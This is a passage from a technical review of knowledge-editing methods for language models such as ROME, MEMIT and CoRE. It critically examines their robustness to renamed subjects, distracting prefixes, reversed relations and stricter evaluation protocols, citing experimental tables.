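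To see where real keys lie, Yan and colleagues compared keys in layer 5 of Llama 2 7B for 100 CounterFact records. They had GPT-4o mini write ten alternative names for each subject, shuffled the tokens of each name into ten random orders, and added random 512-token Wikipedia passages to the prompts. They calculated the overlap defined earlier by dividing each similarity by the subject's similarity to itself. Renaming or shuffling generally reduced the overlap from 1.0 to below 0.4, in some cases to the level of random keys. With the long passages, the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

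By the overlap formula, a renamed subject would therefore usually receive less than 40% of the edit's change. ROME's new values turned out to be much longer than the ones they replaced, so the change is large and even a small share of it can be enough for the edit to work.

They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys resemble those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about basketball statistics ending in "Kobe", and the closest match for the BMW Z3 was one ending in "The Toyota Celica". An edit to a fact about Jordan could therefore affect text about Kobe Bryant. But a search through so much text will always turn up some close matches, and the paper gives only raw similarity scores, which can't be converted into the share of an edit's change that each passage would receive. The matches are evidence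 that keys can be unspecific, but not of how often this changes an answer.

### Tests with renamed and shuffled subjects

The main tests used 400 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. An edit counted as successful if the new answer was the most probable one. The methods tested were ROME, MEMIT, R-ROME (the corrected implementation from *Rebuilding ROME*) and EMMET (a batch version of ROME that keeps its exact constraint). The table gives percentages for Llama 2 7B.

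| Method | Edited prompt | Renamed subject | Shuffled subject | Long context | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 | 96.1 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 73.3 | 30.0 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| R-ROME | 99.7 | 58.9 | 14.7 | 89.5 | 95.8 |
| EMMET | 99.7 | 59.7 | 16.3 | 83.7 | 93.8 |

Yan and colleagues report that ROME's success fell from 100% by 39, 87 and 10.2 percentage points. Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B gave similar results. On zsRE, ROME's efficacy in Llama 2 started lower, at 92.1%, and success fell to 44.4% with renamed subjects and 4.7% with shuffled ones.

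Renaming the subject lowered ROME's score about as much as rewording the sentence around it, which left it at 63.8%, so changed names are only one of its weaknesses. The long passages did much less harm than those used by Ma and colleagues, where ROME's success fell to 55.7%. Their passages were about the subject, while these were random, so content may matter more than length. The two studies also differ in scoring, and Ma and colleagues used the chat version of the model.

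The shuffled names are a questionable test of robustness. A shuffle can turn "Slovenia" into "ia Sloven", which nobody would type and which doesn't clearly refer to anything. Yan and colleagues concede that a shuffled name loses its meaning, and say they include it to show how keys shift when the same tokens change places. The test works for that purpose, but it lacks a baseline for robustness, because it doesn't measure how often the unedited model still gives the old answer after a shuffle. If the model no longer recognizes the subject, it is reasonable for the edit not to take effect, so the 87-point drop is weak evidence about practical use.

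Renaming the subject is a fairer test, because people do use alternative names such as "Republic of Slovenia". But an obscure person may have no real alternative name, and the paper does not report how many of GPT-4o mini's suggested names the unedited model could link to the right fact. Some of the 39 points may therefore come from names that the model could not link to the subject even before the edit.

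### The Robust Edit Pathway

If the model's own keys are the problem, one remedy is to correct them before they reach W. The Robust Edit Pathway (REP) does this with an adapter, a small trained network placed between the key and the edited matrix. It replaces the key k with

k̂ = g(k) · p(k) + k

The projection p computes a correction that should turn the key towards the edited one. The gate g produces one number per token. If that number is below 0.9, the correction is not applied and the key passes through unchanged.

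Training starts by collecting the keys of the subject's variants at their last token. One part of the objective rewards a high whitened similarity between each corrected key and the edited key. Without a further constraint, training simply made the keys longer, so Yan and colleagues scale each corrected key to length one when they compute this similarity. Another part penalizes any movement of the edited key. Training takes ten steps and doesn't use the new answer, because the adapter only has to bring the variants' keys to where the edit already works.

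Half of the variants were used to train the adapter, and the other half tested whether it also handles names it has not seen. The table shows success in Llama 2 before and after adding REP.

| Method and test | Variants seen in training | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, renamed subject | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 |
| ROME, shuffled subject | 13.0 → 59.9 | 13.7 → 28.7 |
| ROME, long context | 89.8 → 91.7 | 89.8 → 91.3 |
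| EMMET, renamed subject | 59.7 → 94.4 | 60.9 → 82.9 |
| EMMET, shuffled subject | 16.3 → 82.7 | 16.5 → 42.5 |

With the REP adapter, ROME gained 27.0 points on renamed subjects seen in training and 12.9 on unseen ones. Because the adapter changes only the keys, these gains support the key-based explanation. REP is less convincing as a practical repair. The paper's headline gain of up to 66.4% is for EMMET on shuffled names that the adapter had trained on. ROME's score on ordinary paraphrases rose by only 3.1 points, to 66.9%. The paper does not compare REP with the simpler option of giving MEMIT each alternative name as a separate edit in the same batch.

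The loss of locality depends on the model. In Llama 2 it was at most 1.6 points, the figure Yan and colleagues cite in their introduction. In Qwen2, locality fell from 95.6% to 91.0% with ROME, from 90.3% to 81.8% with MEMIT and from 92.5% to 76.4% with EMMET. EMMET in Qwen2 also had the largest gain on unseen shuffled names, from 30.0% to 87.1%. A gate that opens readily for new variants probably opens for unrelated subjects too. The published objective has no term that trains the gate to stay closed for unrelated subjects, although the paper calls the training contrastive, which usually implies that it includes such counterexamples.

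On zsRE, REP lowered ROME's efficacy by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. All these tests involve single edits, and Yan and colleagues leave open whether the method works for many edits in a row.

### Symmetry and synonymy

These methods may have a more basic problem than the position of keys. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) questions whether they edit knowledge at all. The knowledge neuron thesis holds that a model stores facts in its feed-forward weights and looks them up there by key. The paper proposes two requirements for an edit that really changes a fact.

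Under symmetry, an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada should also make Canada the country whose capital is Rome. After the ROME method made this edit in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

An edit can also fail when the prompt uses a synonym for the subject. The unedited model completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "dentist", and ROME changed the answer to "lawyer". When the prompt used "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" instead, the edited model still answered "dentist".

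For larger tests, Niu and colleagues used ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts. Its two capital-city relations supplied 234 and 703 cases for testing symmetry. To test synonymy, they edited a person's field of work in 568 cases and then asked for the occupation. For example, after an edit changes Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should answer "linguist" instead of "philosopher". Success again means that the new answer is more probable than the old one. ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of the prompts used for editing.

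| Edit and follow-up question | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the field of work, ask for the occupation | 52.4% | 58.4% |
| Edit a city's country, ask for that country's capital | 23.7% | 33.4% |
| Edit a country's capital, ask for that city's country | 25.2% | 33.6% |

The symmetry scores may reflect no transfer at all. Niu and colleagues give no figures for the unedited models, and an unedited GPT-2 XL already preferred the false answer in 22.2% of CounterFact cases. A lack of transfer would also be expected if, as Meng and colleagues remark, each direction needs its own edit.

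The edit in the Rome example did not rule out Rome remaining the capital of Italy, so "Rome is the capital of Italy" is still a true continuation. Editing in the other direction avoids this ambiguity, because if Ottawa becomes the capital of Italy, the answer to "The capital of Italy is" has to change. The scores are almost the same in both directions, so the ambiguity cannot be the main reason they are low.

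The occupation test has a more serious flaw. Its prompt, "[subject] is a", is the one on which ROME's objective penalizes changes. If "philosopher" is still the more likely completion after the edit, that is partly because ROME was designed to preserve it. The test also leaves the subject's name, and hence its key, unchanged, so it measures something different from the toothache example and the experiments by Yan and colleagues, where the name changes.

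### Word patterns or knowledge

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights hold "token expression patterns", regularities in which words follow which, and that ROME alters these without changing knowledge. Part of their evidence comes from grammar. Using the search method from KN, the older editing method that Ma and colleagues also tested, they found a neuron in the language model BERT that was active for "these" and "those". Suppressing it made plural words less likely, but it also reduced the likelihood of "scattered", which is not plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. They also used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The error persisted when dancers replaced the taxi drivers, but it did not spread to a sentence about pilots.

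This evidence counts against the idea that the weights contain a separate store of facts. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, likewise argue that assigning each fact to a few neurons may be too rigid. The example with the authors is weaker evidence, since ROME is supposed to leave other subjects unchanged and was not being used to change a rule of grammar.

One objection to the argument from symmetry is that unedited models do not reliably pass the test either. A model fine-tuned on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, summarize the original experiments by Berglund and colleagues, in which the correct reversed answer was no more likely than a random one. If symmetry is a condition for knowledge, much of what models learn through ordinary training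 is not knowledge, and ROME's edits are no worse in this respect.

The objection holds only in part, because models can recall many old facts in both directions. Xu and colleagues built a test set of edits to facts that the unedited model could recall in reverse. In Llama 3 8B, the later locate-and-edit method AlphaEdit scored 98.45% in the direction of the edit and 0.88% in reverse. So the edited fact was less complete than the one it replaced. But the training data probably contained the old fact in both orders, while the edit supplied only one. When IKE put the new fact in the prompt, reverse recall reached 51.78%, which suggests that the model can often reverse a fact given in the prompt.

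Whether an edit carries over to the reverse relation can also depend on how the model represents facts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained small models from scratch on the relations within 1,000 invented families. For half of the families they withheld all statements about fathers and mothers, which a model could infer from the other relations. Every model learned its training data perfectly, but only some, trained with a strong penalty on large weights, also inferred nearly all the withheld facts. Edits carried over to the reverse relation in a model that had inferred these facts, but not in one that had failed to, even when the direct edit worked. Only the successful model represented each relation as a matrix linking two people's vectors, which could be transposed to give the inverse relation.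 These models had 206 million weights and were trained only on family trees, so they are far from ordinary language models.

Other work suggests that a model may not need one shared representation to answer in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found signs that the models store the two directions as separate entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that can fill in missing words anywhere in a text and so can, in principle, use a fact in both directions. An edit fitted to one key can still fail when the fact is queried in reverse, and the paper proposes installing keys from both sides of the statement.

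Failed reversals are therefore weak evidence that ROME changes something other than what models normally store. Failures with synonyms and alternative names are stronger evidence, because the unedited model handles these better than reversals. GPT-2 XL originally answered "dentist" for all three words for a toothache, and the edit changed the answer for only one. A fair comparison would still have to account for the model's training data, which presumably linked toothache to dentists in many wordings, whereas ROME was given the new answer in one. None of these studies trained a model on a new fact in a single wording and then compared its handling of synonyms with that of an edited model.

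## Text before the question that brings the old answer back

The Wikipedia articles that Ma and colleagues placed before their questions often brought back the old answer, but the articles were long and could contain clues to that answer. Two studies from 2025 left the question unchanged and used shorter prefixes with known content.

### How CHED builds its prefixes

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, added prefixes to CounterFact's records to make CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset). In one record, the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. Three types of prefix name the subject, the old answer or the new answer, as in "He started playing basketball in high school, impressing everyone with his talent." Three other types contain a word that Wikidata links to one of these, such as Magic Johnson for the subject,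 FIBA (the international basketball federation) for the old answer and "football" for the new one.

Many links are uninformative, because words such as "English" are linked to thousands of entries. Park and colleagues therefore took the ten rarest linked words in each case and kept the five closest in meaning to the subject or answer. GPT-4o mini then used each one in a sentence of at most 20 words that led into the edited prompt. These sentences could not contain the subject or either answer, unless the linked word did.

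This procedure deliberately favors distracting words. In a pilot with MEMIT on Llama 3, sentences with rare words linked to the old answer lowered the success rate from 90.9% to 72.7%, while sentences with common linked words lowered it only to 88.0%.

### Results over 1,000 edits

The main test applied 1,000 edits per method to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. An edit succeeded only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and not the old one. The table gives percentages for Llama 3, with one column for each kind of prefix. PMET and JEEP are successors of MEMIT, FT-M fine-tunes a single layer, and CoRE is the method that Park and colleagues propose. The last column averages five tests, including common-sense questions and programming.

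| Method | No prefix | Subject | Old answer | Linked to old answer | New answer | Locality | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.1 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 86.4 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 93.6 | 34.7 | 47.1 |
| JEEP | 73.5 | 67.9 | 35.9 | 56.0 | 82.3 | 41.0 | 45.9 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 67.8 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 85.2 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 93.5 | 78.0 | 90.5 | 95.3 | 14.7 | 7.4 |
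| FT-M | 73.7 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 36.0 | 16.6 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 89.0 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 95.1 | 34.8 | 47.6 |

Park and colleagues report that a prefix containing the old answer lowered success by 38.2% on Llama 3 and 40.4% on Mistral, while a prefix containing the subject lowered it by 6.1% and 13.3%. They do not say which method these figures describe, but the figures match the average relative decline over the seven editors they tested, including two versions of CoRE. MEMIT's success fell by more than the average when the prefix contained the old answer, from 90.9% to 46.4% on Llama 3 (a relative drop of 49%) and from 86.5% to 50.5% on Mistral (42%).

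The reported declines for words linked to the old answer, 16.48% and 18.2%, are not comparable. The first is close to the average relative decline on Llama 3, which works out at 16.0%. The second matches the average decline in percentage points on Mistral, where the relative decline was about 24%.

On Llama 3, the success rates of EMMET and FT-M fell less than those of other methods when the prefix contained the old answer, but both also destroyed most of the model's general abilities. A model so damaged may give the new answer consistently because it can do little else. On GPT-J, where EMMET did no such damage, its success rate fell from 95.3% to 61.1%.

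All these declines are harder to interpret because the scoring rule can count an edit as a failure even when the model gives the new answer. After an edit that made Dutch the actor Jalil Lespert's mother tongue, the model answered "Dutch" but added that he had a good understanding of French and German. The edit counted as a failure because French was the old answer. Similarly, a prefix about basketball can lead the model to mention basketball again, even if it still says that Jordan plays soccer. When the scoring window was 10 tokens instead of 50, MEMIT succeeded on 86.5% of prompts with words linked to the old answer, compared with 72.7% in the main test. Later mentions of the old answer probably account for much of that difference.

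### Does the content of the prefix matter?

Any prefix shifts the subject's key, so an edit could fail simply because some text comes first. Park and colleagues checked this by replacing the linked words with random ones, and then the whole prefix with a random sentence. They also compared prefixes in plain text with prefixes in a user's chat message. These are MEMIT's success rates on Llama 3 with the 10-token window:

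| Prefix | Plain text | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| Word linked to the old answer | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Random word | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Random sentence | 92.4 | 87.4 |

Random sentences before the question did little harm, so the mere presence of a short prefix does not defeat an edit. Linked words lowered the score by 11 points more than random words when they appeared in a user's message, but the difference was less than two points in plain text. Park and colleagues suspect that chat models give more weight to users' messages because developers train them to satisfy users.

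Their attention measurements support this. In the unedited Llama 3, the word linked to the old answer received more attention than any other word in 62% of plain prefixes and 69% of user messages, compared with 41% and 54% for random words. The grammar of the prefix seems to matter little, since the words "Magic Johnson" alone had about as much effect on the model as a full sentence about him.

### CoRE: fitting the edit to distracting contexts

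MEMIT, like ROME, averages over prefixes, but it generates them from neutral openings such as "The" or "Because", so they have little to do with the fact being edited. CoRE (Context Robust Editing) instead uses fifteen sentences, of which five contain the subject, five the old answer and five the new answer. Ma and colleagues had tried a similar fix on ROME, with longer passages and dialogues.

More varied prefixes create a new risk, because the optimization may fit the value to the peculiarities of each one. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, the model's internal vectors for the same subject differed more between prefixes than before editing, especially in later layers. CoRE therefore adds a penalty to the objective that determines the new value:

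L_prefix = (λ / LD) × Σ_ℓ Σ_{i<j} ‖hᵢ^ℓ − hⱼ^ℓ‖²

Here hᵢ^ℓ is the internal vector at layer ℓ under prefix i, L is the number of layers included, D is the length of the vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is small when the model represents the edited fact almost the same way under every prefix.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a related reason for such a constraint in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. They fine-tuned models on running text and found that the models often recalled a fact only when the question followed the same text that had preceded the fact in training. In their analysis, gradient descent ties a fact to its whole context.

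With the old answer in the prefix, CoRE raised success from MEMIT's 46.4% to 55.4% on Llama 3 and from 50.5% to 63.0% on Mistral. These prefixes resemble the ones CoRE trains on, but CoRE also gained about 10 points on Llama 3 and 9 on Mistral with linked words, which it had not used in training. On Llama 3, the varied prefixes alone raised success with the old answer to only 49.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 55.4%.

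CoRE's scores for locality and general abilities are within about half a point of MEMIT's on both models. It therefore doesn't prevent the damage that MEMIT also causes, and locality on Mistral fell from 40.3% to about 26% with either method. The strength of CoRE's penalty, λ, has to be tuned for each model, ranging from 0.0002 for GPT-J to 0.1 for Mistral, and a stronger penalty tended to reduce edit success when the prompt had no prefix. On GPT-J, EMMET did better than CoRE with every kind of prefix, though its locality was three points lower.

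*SUIT* (2025), which introduces another editing method, reports much higher scores on CHED. When the prefix contains the old answer, the scores are 73.6% for MEMIT, 88.6% for AlphaEdit and 92.0% for its own method. MEMIT's score is 27 points higher than Park and colleagues measured on Llama 3, so differences in set-up seem to affect CHED results as much as the choice of method does.

### Superficial editing

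The second study set out to bring back the old answer and then trace where in the model it came from. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old answer when a certain prefix comes first. They used three kinds of prefix:

- a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, at most three sentences long
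- the old answer repeated several times
- a question that names the subject, the relation and the old answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

They measure OM, the share of cases in which the model's prediction matches the old answer, and OP, the share in which the old answer is more probable than the new one. Higher values mean more superficial editing. The table gives both for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on cases from CounterFact, as OM / OP. The comparison methods are ordinary fine-tuning and MEND, the only method here that trains a second network to compute the edit.

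| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 / 51.7 | 30.7 / 36.0 | 29.1 / 31.4 |
| MEND | 35.2 / 39.6 | 34.5 / 38.4 | 33.7 / 38.4 |
| ROME | 55.0 / 58.2 | 61.7 / 64.0 | 38.4 / 38.4 |
| R-ROME | 55.0 / 57.1 | 64.4 / 68.2 | 40.5 / 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 / 55.0 | 40.2 / 42.4 | 37.2 / 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 / 72.4 | 66.7 / 72.0 | 39.3 / 41.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 / 73.6 | 68.2 / 72.0 | 34.5 / 35.7 |

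Efficacy without a prefix was at least 94.9% for every method. But the reversion rates do not show how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues selected cases in which an edit had failed. They took facts that the unedited model knew, edited them separately with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept only those for which a prefix brought back the old answer after at least one of the edits. They do not report how many facts they discarded.

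The selection also makes the methods hard to rank. PMET and AlphaEdit had the highest rates with summaries and repetitions, even though the selection did not use their failures, so they are probably no more robust than ROME on these facts. The rankings differed on other models. With summaries, MEMIT's OM was lower than ROME's on Qwen2.5 7B (34.5% against 56.0%) but higher on Qwen2.5 14B (74.2% against 59.5%).

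### Where the old answer enters

The residual stream is the vector that each token carries through the layers. Xie and colleagues ran each edited model once on the plain prompt and once with the prefix. They then repeated the plain run, replacing the vector at one token and one layer with its counterpart from the prefixed run. They measured how this changed the probabilities of the two answers.

At the subject's last token, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, the replacement had its effect in the earlier layers, making the new answer less probable but still more probable than the old one. At the last token of the prompt, it had its effect in the later layers and made the old answer more probable than the new one. Xie and colleagues call this the reversal of the residual stream.

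The researchers used the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into word probabilities as if the vector came from the model's last layer, to find the components responsible for bringing back the old answer. At the last token of the prompt, the feed-forward networks consistently lowered the old answer's probability, but some late attention layers, such as layer 27 in Llama 3 after editing with ROME, raised it sharply.

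The same technique showed that, at the subject, the new answer was less probable with the prefix than without it in about layers 5 to 15, but still ranked above the old answer. A shift in the subject's key would explain why the prefix weakened the new fact there without restoring the old one.

Xie and colleagues then set the output of the critical late attention layers to zero in the prefixed run and repeated the replacement at the last token. The old answer no longer overtook the new one. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the team next removed only the heads whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the old answer a probability above 10%. The table shows each answer's average probability in the prefixed run, in percent, before and after this removal.

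| Model | Method | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 56.9 → 37.4 | 15.7 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 57.8 → 36.5 | 11.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 57.5 → 32.4 | 12.2 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ROME | 55.7 → 40.0 | 14.0 → 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MEMIT | 55.0 → 37.3 | 13.8 → 22.2 |

The heads clearly contribute to the reversion, but even without them the old answer remained more probable on average than the new one in all six settings. Some of the decline follows from selecting heads that favored the old answer. Removing an equal number of other late heads would have been a useful control, but Xie and colleagues don't report one.

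Finally, Xie and colleagues used singular value decomposition to break the heads' output matrices into fixed directions. A head's output is a weighted sum of its directions, with weights that depend on the input. In head 7 of layer 31 in Llama 3 edited with ROME, the most influential 5% of directions alone placed the old answer among the five most probable tokens in 62.9% of cases, and the new answer in 2.3%. Removing the top 10% of directions in the identified heads lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.1% to 22.7%. Xie and colleagues offer no repair based on these findings.

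### Erased or outcompeted?

Neither ROME nor MEMIT changes the attention layers. If Xie and colleagues are right, late attention heads can therefore still bring the old answer to the end of the prompt, and the context influences whether the model outputs that answer or the new one. An edit could in this way override a fact without erasing it, as Hase and colleagues suggested.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. A single mask, trained to switch off a small subset of the edited weights, reversed over 70% of ROME and MEMIT edits in a test set. The mask worked by removing excessive attention in later layers, which suggests that edits suppress the old fact partly by changing what those layers attend to. But undoing part of an edit should restore part of the original behavior, so this result is weaker evidence that the old answer remains available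 while the edit is fully in place.

### Would the same text sway an unedited model?

All three prefixes in the superficial editing study concern the old answer, and two always contain it. Even an unedited language model may repeat a word from its prompt, so the late attention heads could be copying the old answer from the prefix instead of retrieving it from the model's memory. Xie and colleagues did not test for this with neutral prefixes or by running comparable prefixes on an unedited model.

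Park and colleagues also ran CHED's prefixes on unedited models, which provides a partial control. When the prefix contained the false new answer, the unedited Llama 3 gave that answer, without mentioning the true one, in 40.1% of cases, compared with 1.3% without a prefix. This 39-point rise is nearly as large as the 44.5 points that MEMIT lost when the prefix contained the old answer. On Mistral, the rise was 32 points and MEMIT's loss was 36. Much of the effect of naming the old answer could therefore be ordinary sensitivity to the prompt.

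The comparison is imperfect because an output with both answers counts as a loss for the edited model but not as a change for the unedited one, which makes the edited model look more easily swayed. On the other hand, unedited models have not learned all of CounterFact's facts, and they are presumably easier to sway where they have no firm answer. Editing may also change how a model responds to context in general. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports effects on unedited facts.

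Linked words are a better test because they usually don't state the answer. Words linked to the new answer raised its rate in the unedited Llama 3 by 12 points, while words linked to the old answer lowered MEMIT's score by 18 points. On GPT-J, the two changes were 10 and 24 points, a larger difference. Edited facts therefore seem somewhat more fragile than unedited ones, although the 50-token scoring rule may exaggerate the gap.

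A later experiment brought back old answers without naming them. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a sequence of 16 input vectors to restore the old answers to 1,000 edited facts when placed before the prompt. They then placed the same sequence before prompts about 1,000 other edited facts. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, it restored the unedited model's top prediction in 80.07% of these cases, and a version made of ordinary tokens reached 49.0%. One fixed prefix cannot contain the old answers to so many unseen facts, so the edited model must still have held the information needed to produce most of them.

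The prefix may work by moving the subjects' keys away from the edited ones, so that the original weights determine the answer. It may also improve recall more generally, since such prefixes raised unedited models' factual recall by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting.

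## Retesting with free generation, negated questions and reasoning models

Most of the failures described so far appear when the prompt changes, while reported success on the exact prompt used for editing usually stayed close to 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, investigated how much of that success depends on the scoring. They used edits to correct questions that a model had answered wrongly, then tested the edited model with standard question-answering methods. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama 2 7B chat, compared with about 96% in the usual editing tests.

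### How teacher forcing gives credit for a wrong answer

In free generation, a model bases each new token of its answer on the tokens it has already written. Under teacher forcing, the test program supplies the correct earlier tokens, even if the model predicted different ones.

One question in the study asks whom Grete Stern married, and the edit should produce the answer "Horacio Coppola". Suppose that the model splits this name into the tokens "Hor", "acio" and "Coppola", and that the edit has failed, so the model begins its answer with "Carlos":

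| Step | Answer tokens supplied | Model's prediction | Correct token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Carlos | Hor | no |
| 2 | Hor | acio | acio | yes |
| 3 | Hor, acio | Coppola | Coppola | yes |

Two of the three tokens match, so the edit scores 67%. In free generation, the model would continue from "Carlos" and name the wrong husband. The two matches are also weak evidence that the edit worked, because a model can complete "Hor" to "Horacio" without having stored any facts about Grete Stern.

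The usual protocol also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, so the test never shows what the model would write next. Yang and colleagues compared this protocol with a more realistic one that differs in four respects:

| Part of the test | Usual protocol | Realistic protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the question alone | a short instruction, then the question |
| Generation | teacher forcing | free generation |
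| Length | cut to the length of the correct answer | until a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker |
| Scoring | share of matching tokens | GPT-4o-mini judges the whole answer right or wrong |

### Correcting a model's own errors

The test set, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and paraphrased the question. Yang and colleagues used only the questions that the unedited model got wrong, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. They made one edit at a time. They also ran both protocols on zsRE and CounterFact.

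The table gives results for Llama 3 8B as percentages, first under the usual protocol and then under the realistic one. The ROME results come from the corrected version, R-ROME. GRACE and WISE keep edits in a separate memory.

| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit | QAEdit, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.6 → 82.0 | 99.9 → 87.7 | 98.7 → 69.1 | 86.5 → 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 98.2 → 80.3 | 99.8 → 88.2 | 96.7 → 64.9 | 88.6 → 56.6 |
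| FT-M | 100.0 → 70.6 | 100.0 → 91.6 | 100.0 → 56.0 | 98.8 → 57.6 |
| GRACE | 99.9 → 3.6 | 100.0 → 0.8 | 99.9 → 1.8 | 36.6 → 10.3 |
| WISE | 85.9 → 9.1 | 80.7 → 21.2 | 91.0 → 12.1 | 87.6 → 13.8 |

The headline average of 38.5% understates how well locate-and-edit methods did. On Llama 2, ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while GRACE's 1.2% and WISE's 21.6% pulled the average down. ROME and MEMIT still lost a large part of their reported success, and they lost some on the older test sets too, so harder questions cannot fully explain the drop.

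The realistic protocol gave higher scores in some cases. On CounterFact paraphrases in Llama 3, ROME's score rose from 42.2% to 49.1% and MEMIT's from 51.6% to 55.7%. This may be because a judge can accept a correct answer that token matching marks as wrong for its different wording.

### Which part of the test lowers the score

Yang and colleagues then changed the parts of the protocol separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. Their results can be arranged as a sequence in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

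| Protocol | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add the instruction | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Generate freely | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use the judge | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Output length mattered more than teacher forcing for ROME and MEMIT, although the paper's abstract singles out teacher forcing. Free generation lowered ROME's score by 7.9 points, while removing the length limit and letting the model stop by itself lowered it by 22.7. Without the instruction, free generation lowered the score by less than two points, but removing the length limit lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%. The instruction apparently makes it harder for the model to recall the edited answer but easier to stop after giving it.

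The table is more reliable for the relative size of these effects than for their exact values. ROME's final score of 55.6% is 13.5 points below its score on the full set of questions. A random sample of 3,000 should not differ from the full set by that much, and Yang and colleagues don't explain the gap.

The extra text was often repetitive, irrelevant or wrong. After an edit about the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name. Another model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, continued the correct answer "April 1st" with "ends at noon on April 2nd". ROME's optimization raises the probability of the new answer but does nothing to make the model stop there.

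On CounterFact with Llama 2 7B chat, ROME scored 83.6% under the realistic protocol, compared with 99.9% in Ma and colleagues' test, which only required the new answer to appear in the first sentence. The edited model can therefore usually produce the new fact when given the prompt used for the edit, but it often fails to give an acceptable complete answer. It is unclear how much of this failure the edit causes, because the study does not measure how often an unedited model gives a correct answer and then makes it wrong by continuing.

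GRACE mostly failed to produce the correct answer once an instruction preceded the question. The table shows that its score had already fallen to 3.6% while the output was still cut to the answer's length. Yang and colleagues instead attribute its poor results mainly to errors after the correct answer.

The choice of scoring protocol matters much less after many sequential edits. After 1,000 edits on QAEdit, ROME and MEMIT scored at most 0.2% under the realistic protocol and at most 11.4% under the usual one. The paper reports an average of 9.3% for all methods except FT-M, but that figure includes FT-M, and the average without it is about 3%. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but it also changed most of the model's answers to unrelated questions.

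### Four pairings of edits and questions

A test can also be lenient by never asking a question to which the new answer would be wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added such questions by negating the edited sentence, the test prompt or both. In their main example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English:

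| Pairing | Edited sentence ends | Test prompt ends | Is "English" consistent with the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | "is English" | "is" | yes |
| PN | "is English" | "is not" | no |
| NN | "is not English" | "is not" | yes |
| NP | "is not English" | "is" | no |

For all four pairings, Liu and colleagues measured how often the model answered "English". They call this efficacy for PP and NN and hallucination for PN and NP. Rectified efficacy is efficacy minus hallucination. There are four ways to subtract a hallucination score from an efficacy score, and their average simplifies to

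rectified efficacy = (PP + NN)/2 − (PN + NP)/2

A perfect method would score 100. A method that always produced the new answer, regardless of the word "not", would score 0.

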